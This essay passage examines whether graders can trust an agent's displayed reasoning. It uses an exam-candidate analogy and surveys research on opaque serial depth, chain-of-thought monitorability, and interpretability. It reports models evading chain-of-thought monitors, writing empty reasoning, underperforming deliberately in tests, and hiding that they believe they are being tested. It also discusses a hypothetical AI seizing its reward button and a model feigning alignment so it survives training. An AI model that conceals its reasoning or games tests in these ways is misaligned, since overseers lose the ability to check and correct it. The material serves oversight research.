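Suppose an adviser writes thirty pages of honest analysis comparing two investment funds, finds them about equally good, and recommends the one that pays her a commission. She couldn't have done that analysis in her head, so nearly all her real reasoning is on the page, as the bounded-agent reply predicts. But the commission decided her choice, and comparing the funds on that point was so simple that no limit on her memory or time could have forced her to write it down.

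The reply concerns how much reasoning an agent can hide, but a client may care more about which part is missing. A limit on hidden reasoning protects the client best when the visible work settles the answer. If the thirty pages had shown that one fund returned 4% a year more at the same risk, the adviser could not have recommended the other without contradicting her analysis or falsifying part of it, and a careful reader might catch either. A short hidden thought can influence the recommendation more when the written reasons leave more of the choice open.

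Limits on thinking can also give an agent a motive to fake its reasoning. Halpern and Pass describe someone who has to guess a fact from a series of clues, each of which takes some effort to process. After a certain number, another clue is no longer worth the effort, so it makes sense to ignore the rest. If a client expects the adviser to weigh twenty reports, she has a reason to read six, decide, and write as though she had weighed them all.

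### When capacity grows

Tom is below the 0.4 threshold now, but practice could improve his eye for ragged shapes and raise his *p* from 0.3 to 0.5. The exam would then no longer keep him honest, and the examiner may see only that he uses the textbook method more often. She could check him each year by showing him shapes and allowing no paper, but if he knows what the check is for, he has a reason to do badly. She could also set harder questions, as long as she can still mark them herself.

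Practice can also help her. Suppose Tom gets better at the textbook method until he is right nine times out of ten and we subtract only 1 for his effort. The method is then worth 9 + 10 − 1 = 18, while hiding a perfect guess is worth 17, so he has no reason to hide anything, however much he can do in his head.

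## How much language models can work out without writing it down

When the examiner tests how well Tom judges shapes in his head, she learns only what he lets her see. To find out how much a language model can work out without writing it down, we can instead start from its design, because its developers know what operations it performs before writing each word.

Most language models are transformers, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom. Each layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as written text.

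Suppose a transformer is given Tom's counting problem, which takes 111 steps to get from 27 to 1, each depending on the one before. If one pass through its layers can carry out at most 40 steps, and the model hasn't memorised the answer or learned a shortcut, it needs at least three passes. It therefore has to write down its intermediate result at least twice.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) relied on this kind of limit when they recommended reading models' chains of thought for signs of bad intentions, though they warned that the opportunity might be fragile. The limit guarantees little, because the model in the example could show a reader only two of the 110 numbers between 27 and 1.

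### Counting the steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, to quantify how much a model can work out without writing it down. It treats the model as a circuit of gates, each of which does something basic to one or two numbers, such as adding them or picking the larger. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Counting the model's layers would be simpler, but engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer.

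Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, because eight numbers become four, then two, then one. Depth is therefore the time a calculation would take with unlimited helpers, so Tom's twenty friends can't reduce it.

Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the shallowest:

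Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute *f*, of the longest path in the circuit.

A circuit has a "reasonable size" if its number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of model parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without this condition, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for nearly anything, even though no one could memorise such a table.

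Finally, we mark every point in the circuit where something readable appears, such as a token. The *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one marked point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one pass through its layers.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same thing gives an upper bound on its depth. We can use the model itself as that circuit, once we break its long sums into additions of two numbers. To get the bound, we trace every route from a readable point back to the previous readable points and count the steps on the longest one.

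Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
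- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in pairs, which takes 3.

The network does 24 multiplications, but the bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 because most of them happen at the same time.

This bound is far too high. The network takes in one number and outputs another, and its graph is made of straight lines joined end to end. The definition allows such a function as a single gate, so the network's true depth is 1. Real models take in thousands of numbers at once and are harder to simplify this way, but their bounds may also be well above their true depths.

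For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. With 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the text would add only 20. Gemma 3 1B has about a twenty-seventh as many parameters but a bound of 4,490, so most of the larger model's extra computing happens in parallel.

The bound of 11,662 counts single additions and multiplications. Checking whether a number is even and then halving it, as in Tom's counting problem, might take a network many of these operations, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can do 11,662 steps of that problem without writing them down.

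Complexity theory gives some reason to think that the limit matters for concealment. If conjectures that most experts believe are true, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. One of these problems is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass through its layers, and a model with an elaborate secret scheme would need to plan.

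Some other designs carry an unreadable state forward from each token to the next, so a hidden calculation can continue across the whole text. The length of the longest hidden path then grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 50 layers and 100,000 tokens, that path would go through about 100,050 stages, compared with 50 in an ordinary transformer. If a model can also store unreadable notes and come back to them later, the length has no limit, because any amount of work may have gone into the notes.

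### Which points count as readable

All of these figures depend on which points we mark. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the measure, but suggest two ways to make it. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point. The other is to look at what training rewarded there. A model trained to predict human text will tend to use words as people do. Later training on hard problems also rewards reasoning that works, whether or not anyone can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped chains of thought less than the original training, but that it might matter more if developers do much more of it.

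*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a point in a model's computation as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", if it meets three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce material there that people can understand, which includes code and images. Its developers must not have added anything to what it can output there, such as invented symbols or raw internal numbers, or changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data.

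The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer has a model choose several tokens at once, adds up the numbers that represent them, and feeds the total back in. Although each token is an ordinary word, nothing in human writing shows what the sum of "cat" and "Tuesday" would mean. The condition also excludes text that developers have heavily trained to encode a model's hidden states, even if it looks like English.

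Under this rule, every token in a model's chain of thought counts as readable even if later training makes the text illegible, because the model started out writing like people. Tom's private shorthand would likewise count as readable because he once learned to write English. Sheffield and colleagues accept this odd result so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts, from the design, the training plan and the way people will use the model. They recommend reporting the depth alongside direct tests of how much a chain of thought reveals. It can't replace those tests, because a grader can know the depth without knowing whether she can read what the model wrote.

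They also define gates differently, allowing any function of two 32-bit numbers and up to 10²⁶ gates in a circuit, so their depths aren't directly comparable with the Gemma figures. By their measure, the depth of models that anyone can download has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. They expect slow growth to continue if developers only make ordinary transformers bigger, but a design that carries hidden states through the whole text could greatly increase depth.

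The measure can also miss dangerous abilities that a shallow model learns from a deep model's output. For example, the shallow model might learn to hide messages in its reasoning, even if it could not have learned to do so alone. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to say when they have trained a model on a deeper model's output.

### A model that revises the whole page

How much DiffusionGemma, another Google model, can work out without writing it down depends heavily on which points in its process count as readable. It fills a fixed stretch of text, called a canvas, with random tokens and then revises them all together, up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, which a person can read, and a long list of numbers for each position, which a person can't. The numbers blend the tokens the model is still considering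 for that position.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculate DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth twice, first treating its intermediate states as unreadable and then as readable. They compare it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model Google based it on.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 |
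| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 |

The bound is 28.6 times that of the ordinary model if nobody can read the intermediate states, and 1.1 times if somebody can. The larger figure is for a model that makes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third of its value.

Engels and colleagues tested which number to believe by limiting what the model could pass from one revision to the next. At each position they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, and removed the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so the information it needed to carry forward fitted into a few tokens per position.

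Those tokens could still have been a private code. Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 requests from real users and compared its candidate tokens with the ones it finally wrote. Most candidates above the 3% threshold matched or resembled the final token in that position or one nearby, so they look like drafts of the answer. The eight most likely candidates included more that made no sense, because the first often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were close to arbitrary. Tests of how much a monitor could learn from a model's output gave similar results for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

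I think the smaller number describes this model better, though being able to read the canvas may not tell the reader how the model reached its answer. Every token in the canvas can change at every revision, so later words can shape earlier ones. A model like this could settle the answer on the last line first and then fill in the working above it, as Tom did with 1/4.

A reader could see that happen in the full set of drafts, but not in the finished text alone. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on details of how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma, and that later models which reason in hidden states could be much more opaque.

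The bounds are loose here too. The same calculation gives 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which is lower than the 21,235 for the smaller Gemma 4 26B A4B. The smaller model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had concluded that such models probably have lower depth than models that use all their parameters. Either this pair is an exception or 21,235 is well above the smaller model's true depth.

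### Answering at once

Opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on what a model could work out unseen, but researchers have to test a model to find out how much of that it can do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines two abilities that correspond closely to premises of the regress argument. A model's ability to reason without a chain of thought matters for the room premise, and its ability to control what its chain of thought says matters for independence.

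OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought after better pretraining, and that some design changes also help. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers measure how well it went by *perplexity*, which is lower when the predictions are better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores as logarithms, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

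A December post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without writing their reasoning down. The post treats the link as causal. A correlation across successive models can't establish that, since developers change many things between models, but there is a plausible mechanism. Human writing leaves out most of the thinking behind it. To predict the result of a sum in a textbook that doesn't show the working, a model has to do the sum in a single forward pass, so pretraining directly rewards unwritten reasoning.

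Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of the progress during that period came from training after pretraining and from getting models to reason in writing that people could read. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity measures only pretraining, and that scores from different developers are hard to compare.

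None of this requires a deeper model. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". So the limit on what models can work out without writing it down may have risen very little. They may have learned to do more within that limit, just as Tom can get better at mental arithmetic without his memory getting any bigger.

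A looped transformer can also raise the limit on unwritten reasoning by sending its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Three passes perform about three times as many dependent steps as one, without adding parameters or text to read. According to press reports, Astra works this way. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) describes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that makes it more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report confused but did not deny that the model was deeper.

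Pachocki's factor of two doesn't rule out looping, since a stack of layers half as deep as GPT-4's, run four times, would be twice as deep in effect. But The Stack reports that OpenAI says it is confident that design changes did not cause Astra's chain of thought to reveal less. OpenAI says the drop goes along with the model's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning.

### Controlling what the page says

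A model that can work out a lot without writing it down could still be bad at faking its reasoning, because it might be unable to keep what it was thinking out of its chain of thought. In March 2026, researchers had good evidence that models were bad at keeping their thinking out of it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, in a field such as science or programming, with an instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid certain words that the problem naturally brings up. Its score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

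In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, OpenAI and its collaborators tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about what to write in their chain of thought. No current leading model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. One instruction was to think through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that kind 5% of the time. Models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, and then went on breaking it.

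Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems cut the score to less than a tenth of what it had been. This was reassuring for graders, because the training that made models better at reasoning seemed to make them worse at disguising it.

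Six months later the picture was different. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these scores from the system card for Astra, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

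These scores depend heavily on the length of the reasoning, so they should only be compared with figures from March for similar lengths. The Decoder reports, for example, that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought at 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,500 tokens of English, and control was already known to fall as reasoning gets longer. Within the one length band, though, the score rose more than thirtyfold in two steps.

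OpenAI's November study also complicates the reassuring result about training, because it found that training by reward or on text written by other models can increase control. The small model from March evidently wasn't a reliable guide to larger ones.

Following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from describing a method the model didn't use. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor. A high score shows that a model can shape its text while it solves a problem. The independence premise depends on whether the model can also write a convincing false account, which is a harder question.

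A chain of thought can also be true and still leave out what mattered. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence a model's written steps without appearing in them, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

### What Astra leaves out

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would evade monitoring. Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that its chain of thought was being monitored, and the monitor caught even less when Astra was instructed to evade it. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks had no chain of thought and consisted only of tool commands. The Stack quotes OpenAI describing chains of thought that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", including more that were empty or nearly empty.

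The easiest way for a model to conceal its reasoning is to write none down, as Tom did when he left his rough sheet blank and judged the shapes in his head. The model must be able to do the task without written steps, but it doesn't have to invent a false account, so it can conceal its reasoning this way even if the independence premise fails. A blank page is also easier to notice than a false account, and a grader can treat it as a warning.

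OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is what we would expect if the bounded-agent reply is right. OpenAI adds that its evidence comes mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

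These tests can also underestimate a model. Tom might do badly on purpose in the examiner's yearly check, and OpenAI found examples of deliberate underperformance when it tested Astra. A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's hidden capacity, while opaque serial depth is an upper bound. The gap between them is wide, and nobody can yet say how many steps of a real plan it corresponds to.

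Language models are becoming able to work out more without writing it down. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI expects the main current methods of checking models' alignment to get worse as log-perplexity falls towards 0.7. The company proposes that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they reach a definite monitoring goal, such as developing a successor to reading the chain of thought.

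For now, models of the ordinary design still have to write out long serial reasoning, but the tasks short enough to do without writing are getting harder and more useful. A developer can partly reverse this by choosing a weaker model and letting it write more. Earlier OpenAI research, as Inc. Russia describes it, found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing for the same result, and a company that answers millions of requests would have to pay for the extra computing on each one.

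## Embedded agents: when the thinking itself can be observed

A developer who runs a language model can copy every number it computes between one token and the next, because the computation happens on the developer's own machines. Tom's thinking is harder to observe, but an invigilator can still learn something about it by timing him. The embedded-agent reply to the regress relies on traces like these.

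### Inside and outside the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two players, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his mind is big enough to model the whole game. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life. Her brain is part of the world she is trying to change, and it is far too small to hold an accurate model of that world.

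They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because these agents exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is the extreme case. It takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and is too powerful for any computer to run. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

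Demski and Garrabrant focus mainly on the trouble this causes Emmy, who can't treat the world as a function and pick the best input. But their contrast also shows that the regress argument assumes Tom is like Alexei. The question paper is his screen and the page is his controller. His real reasoning takes effort, but the reward S(*w*, *a*) depends only on what he hands in, and nothing else in the exam room changes while he thinks. The argument works only in a setting like this, where computation leaves no trace that a grader could use.

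Demski and Garrabrant have to add this assumption explicitly in one of their examples, a card game. They put one player, Bob, in the next room, where he "can't read any tells" from the other player's face. In a real exam, the invigilator is in the same room as the candidates and could see such tells.

Being part of the world also gives Tom new ways to cheat. Alexei can't change how the game keeps score, but an embedded agent might be able to. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if programmers rewarded AIXI by pressing a button, it would earn more by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers wanted. Tom could similarly tamper with the invigilator's watch.

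Tom can also do some of his thinking outside his body. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large enough environment may contain other copies of the agent. If Tom had a twin down the corridor who worked out the answers and signalled them to him, an invigilator who watched only Tom would miss most of the reasoning. So an embedded agent's thinking isn't necessarily hidden, but the grader still has to work out where it happens.

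### What a stopwatch can show

Suppose 200 candidates use a computer to answer the question about the four shapes, and the computer logs how long each of them takes to pick a shape. A hundred judge by eye and a hundred calculate the areas, but afterwards they all write up the textbook method as their working. Ninety of those who judge by eye pick within a minute, and so do ten of those who calculate, because they are quick at arithmetic.

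As long as no candidate knows about the log, 90% of picks made within a minute come from candidates who guessed, and 90% of slower picks come from candidates who calculated. The examiner can therefore tell most of them apart even though their pages look the same. She learns roughly how much hidden work each candidate did, but not what it was. A quick candidate may have judged by eye, remembered the question from a practice paper or picked at random.

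Suppose the candidates hear that quick picks will lose marks. Some of the ninety quick guessers then choose a shape but wait until the minute is up to click on it.

| Quick guessers who wait | Quick picks that are guesses | Slow picks that are calculated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| 72 | 18 of 28 (64%) | 90 of 172 (52%) |
| All 90 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 90 of 190 (47%) |

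Once most of them wait, she can learn almost nothing from a slow pick. When all of them wait, only ten candidates still lose marks for being quick, and those ten used the method she wanted.

Waiting takes time Tom could use for something else. Faking beat both honest options by 5 marks, so he will wait unless the lost minute lowers his total by more than 5. If he can see the next question, he can work on it in the meantime and lose nothing. He loses more by waiting if the examiner shows one question at a time.

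Tom can take longer than his thinking requires but not less time, so the time he takes is an upper limit on how much he thought during the exam. This doesn't help an examiner who suspects that he thought too little, because Tom could have waited before answering. It is more useful to a client who worries that an adviser is thinking too much, perhaps about how to mislead her. An adviser who answers a new question in two seconds can't have spent ten minutes scheming about it. To disguise long thinking, he would have to be equally slow on every question, including easy ones.

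Energy and memory use give the same kind of evidence, since an agent can waste either but can't compute without them. They reveal little about an ordinary language model, though, because it performs nearly the same number of operations for an obvious token as for a difficult one. Its electricity use shows roughly how much text it processed but almost nothing about what it computed. To learn that, a grader has to examine the model's internal activations.

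### Reading the mechanism

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants a person who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it, and she is either an amazing judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. Promises would not help the applicant, since she can check whether they are that kind of person. An examiner with the same access could give marks for the division itself, which no fair exam can do. But an applicant who steals only rarely and at random might still get the job, because the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing.

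Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's code whether the program has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) proves the theorem in an abstract form. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the theorem concerns what a program computes, not how its code is written. It therefore covers "simplifies every fraction correctly" but not "contains the word 'divide'".

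For the proof, suppose the examiner has a checker that can read any program and always tell whether it simplifies every fraction correctly. A candidate could write a program that runs this checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the program cancels digits like Tom, and if the verdict is "incorrect", it divides like Ruth. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem for someone mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

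The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the examiner may still be able to settle particular cases. Ruth's program, for example, could be short enough to check by hand. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs with fixed limits. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that if a program always stops within a set number of steps and has limited memory, a checker can decide such properties by trying every possibility. The candidate's trick then fails because trying every possibility takes longer than the program's time limit, so the program can't run the checker on itself.

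Every real candidate has fixed limits, so in practice computing time is what keeps the examiner from testing every case. There are about 100 million fractions whose top and bottom have at most four digits, and a computer that tests a million per second would finish in under two minutes. With up to twenty digits there are about 10⁴⁰, and a computer that tests a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years.

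In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe sum up Rice's result as "Programs are completely nontransparent". They follow two earlier researchers in looking for a counterpart for circuits, which have a fixed number of inputs. Anyone can learn what such a circuit does by trying all its inputs, so a counterpart has to be about how much work it takes to find out. The same applies to one pass through a language model's layers, which is also a finite circuit.

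The examiner may not need to know what Tom would do with every fraction. If she only wants to know how he got this answer, a record of everything his brain did during the question would be long but finite, though she would still have to make sense of it. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau tells Mounk that artificial networks provide "an embarrassment of data". Neuroscientists can spend five years studying a handful of neurons, whereas a computer scientist can record billions of signals in minutes, and the hard part is sifting through them.

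Bau divides the task into finding out what information a network has and what information it uses. A grader needs both, as Tom's case shows. He knows the textbook method well enough to write it out, so a scan would find it in his head even when he guessed. To tell whether he used it, the examiner would have to find out whether he would have chosen a different shape if the areas he knew or believed had been different.

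Researchers have built tools that translate a language model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

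Anthropic's interpretability team worries that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so it now sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### A grader smaller than the agent

Tom's examiner can understand any thought that Tom is likely to have. Other graders are less capable than the agents they grade. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an adult trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The adult may notice that, by asking the right questions, they can make the toddler seem to want almost anything, so the toddler is a poor supervisor for its helper. Even a complete recording of the adult's brain wouldn't help the toddler supervise much better.

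A grader can sometimes trust an agent without following all its reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through a new city, where you choose the route beforehand and trust your future self to work out the details. But the grader needs some basis for that trust. If she can't read the whole record, she has to rely on part of it, and which part she sees depends on who chooses it.

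*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how true reports can mislead. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and someone flips it 10,000 times, it should land tails about 100 times. A reporter who describes only those 100 flips can convince an audience that the coin nearly always lands tails. But if the audience knows the total number of flips and knows that the reporter mentions every tail and nothing else, it can infer from the same reports that the coin lands tails about 1% of the time. The reports are misleading only if the audience is wrong about how the reporter chose them.

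A reader who knows how the evidence was selected can also learn from what is missing. In the card game, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. He then states the probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she shows the card whenever it is low, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, he can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents each time. So before drawing, she would like to commit to never showing her card.

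Tom's blank rough sheet works the same way. If only guessers leave the sheet blank, the examiner can conclude that Tom guessed. But she can't conclude anything about him from a blank sheet if every candidate does all their rough thinking in their head.

It is much harder for a grader to correct for selective evidence when the agent knows how she thinks and chooses the evidence accordingly. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether any judgement can anticipate the problems with proposals optimized to look good to it, and they don't think human judgement could. The grader would have to work out why a cleverer agent had shown her this evidence, when the agent had already considered how she would reason about it.

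One defence is for her to choose at random which steps to read. Suppose a log of the agent's thinking has a million steps and she can read 1,000 of them. If 1% of the steps are dishonest, the chance that she misses them all is about 1 in 23,000. If only 100 of the million are dishonest, she will miss them all about 90% of the time, and an adviser's thought about commission might take up fewer than 100 steps. Random reading is good at catching long schemes but bad at catching short, decisive thoughts, which an agent with limited hidden capacity could also have without writing them down.

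### Does this end the regress?

The regress can continue even if an examiner records everything that affects Tom's page. Activity that she records but can't interpret doesn't affect his grade, so it still counts as scratch paper. Tom can therefore hide his reasoning by thinking in a way she doesn't understand, even though he has nowhere left to think unobserved.

This is still harder for Tom than using a fresh sheet of paper, because he can decide what to write but has little control over which of his neurons fire. If changing how he thinks makes him think less well, then his thinking gets worse each time he adapts to an improvement in the examiner's reading. Selection could still favour candidates whose thoughts are hard to interpret, even if none of them can change their thinking at will.

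The tool that does the interpreting may also need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training method rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the numbers. It doesn't directly reward truth or readability, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods. Still, a grader who uses such a translator also has to investigate where its descriptions come from.

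That extra level differs from the ones Tom climbs because the translator doesn't have to serve his interests. If nobody rewards Tom for what the translation contains, he has no reason to influence it. The translator may make mistakes, but the grader can look for them by testing it on activity whose meaning she already knows. She has an ordinary measurement problem as long as she doesn't grade Tom on the translation.

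### Reading without rewarding

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), MacDermott uses a numerical example to illustrate the difference between reading and rewarding. In the example, developers have a list of ideas for training an AI that shares their aims, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad ones fail. Any bad model that fails would need only a tiny change to pass.

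Suppose the developers penalize a model during training whenever it fails the test. The model they end up with passes, but MacDermott expects the chance that it is good to remain about 10%, because training will mostly turn bad models that fail into bad models that pass. Now suppose they run the test only after training and discard any model that fails. Of 1,000 models, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those pass. So half of the models that pass are good. This approach requires training between five and six models, on average, for each one the developers keep.

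MacDermott also gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster round the corner announcing the prize and the phrase, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and claims the money. Bob's test is useless because people can prepare for it.

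The benefit depends on how many models are good to begin with and how well the test separates them from bad ones. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance to just 2%. Several independent tests can do much better than one. With two tests as good as the one in the main example, 81 good models and 9 bad ones would pass both, so 90% of the models that passed would be good, though the developers would have to train about eleven models for each one that passed. A commenter objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, testing can't produce a good model.

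*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects a strict division between training and testing measures. Ordinary training objectives already overlap with many signs of good behaviour, so developers have to decide which signs to train on and which to keep for testing.

MacDermott's calculations also assume that the models don't respond to the test. A model that knows about the test and wants to survive is more like someone who has read Bob's poster. Demski and Garrabrant describe how a search for good programs might find one with its own aims, which performs well only so that the searchers keep it, while it looks for signs that training has ended. Avoiding deletion is a reward for such an agent. An agent has no direct reason to move its reasoning out of a level that the grader reads but never rewards, but it may have an indirect reason if the reading affects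 what happens to the agent.

Developers act on what they read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout training and using them to help decide whether to continue or change the training. This puts less pressure on the model than including those signs in the reward at every step. How much concealment it encourages depends on how often developers intervene and whether the model can foresee the interventions.

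An easier option for Tom's examiner is to keep the log of answering times to herself until the marks are final, then use it to find the questions most people guessed on and replace them next year. Tom will have left by then, and his mark will be the same whether he answers at once or waits for the minute to pass, so he has no reason to wait.

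## What happened when displayed reasoning was graded

Tom's marks come from invented figures, so they can show what follows from the premises of the regress argument, but not how people or machines behave when someone starts judging their reasoning. The best-documented human case is the committee that sets US interest rates, whose members learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read what they said in meetings. Companies that train language models have since supplied more cases, some by accident.

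### An expert who stops using her evidence

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives a model in which seeing more of an expert's work is not always better for the employer, though employers tend to assume it is.

Suppose a company hires a forecaster to say whether demand for its product will boom or slump. Both are equally likely, and half of all forecasters are good. When a boom is coming, a good forecaster's evidence always points to it, but when a slump is coming, her evidence is equally likely to point either way. A bad forecaster's evidence is worthless. Nobody, including the forecaster, knows which kind she is, and she wants the company to think she is good.

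If the company learns only whether the forecaster was right, a correct forecast raises the chance that she is good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 40%. She therefore wants to be right as often as possible, so she follows her evidence. Forecasters who do this are right five times out of eight.

Now suppose the company also sees which forecast she made. If it assumes that she follows her evidence, these are the chances it will give of her being good:

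| Her forecast | A boom follows | A slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Slump | 0 | 1/2 |

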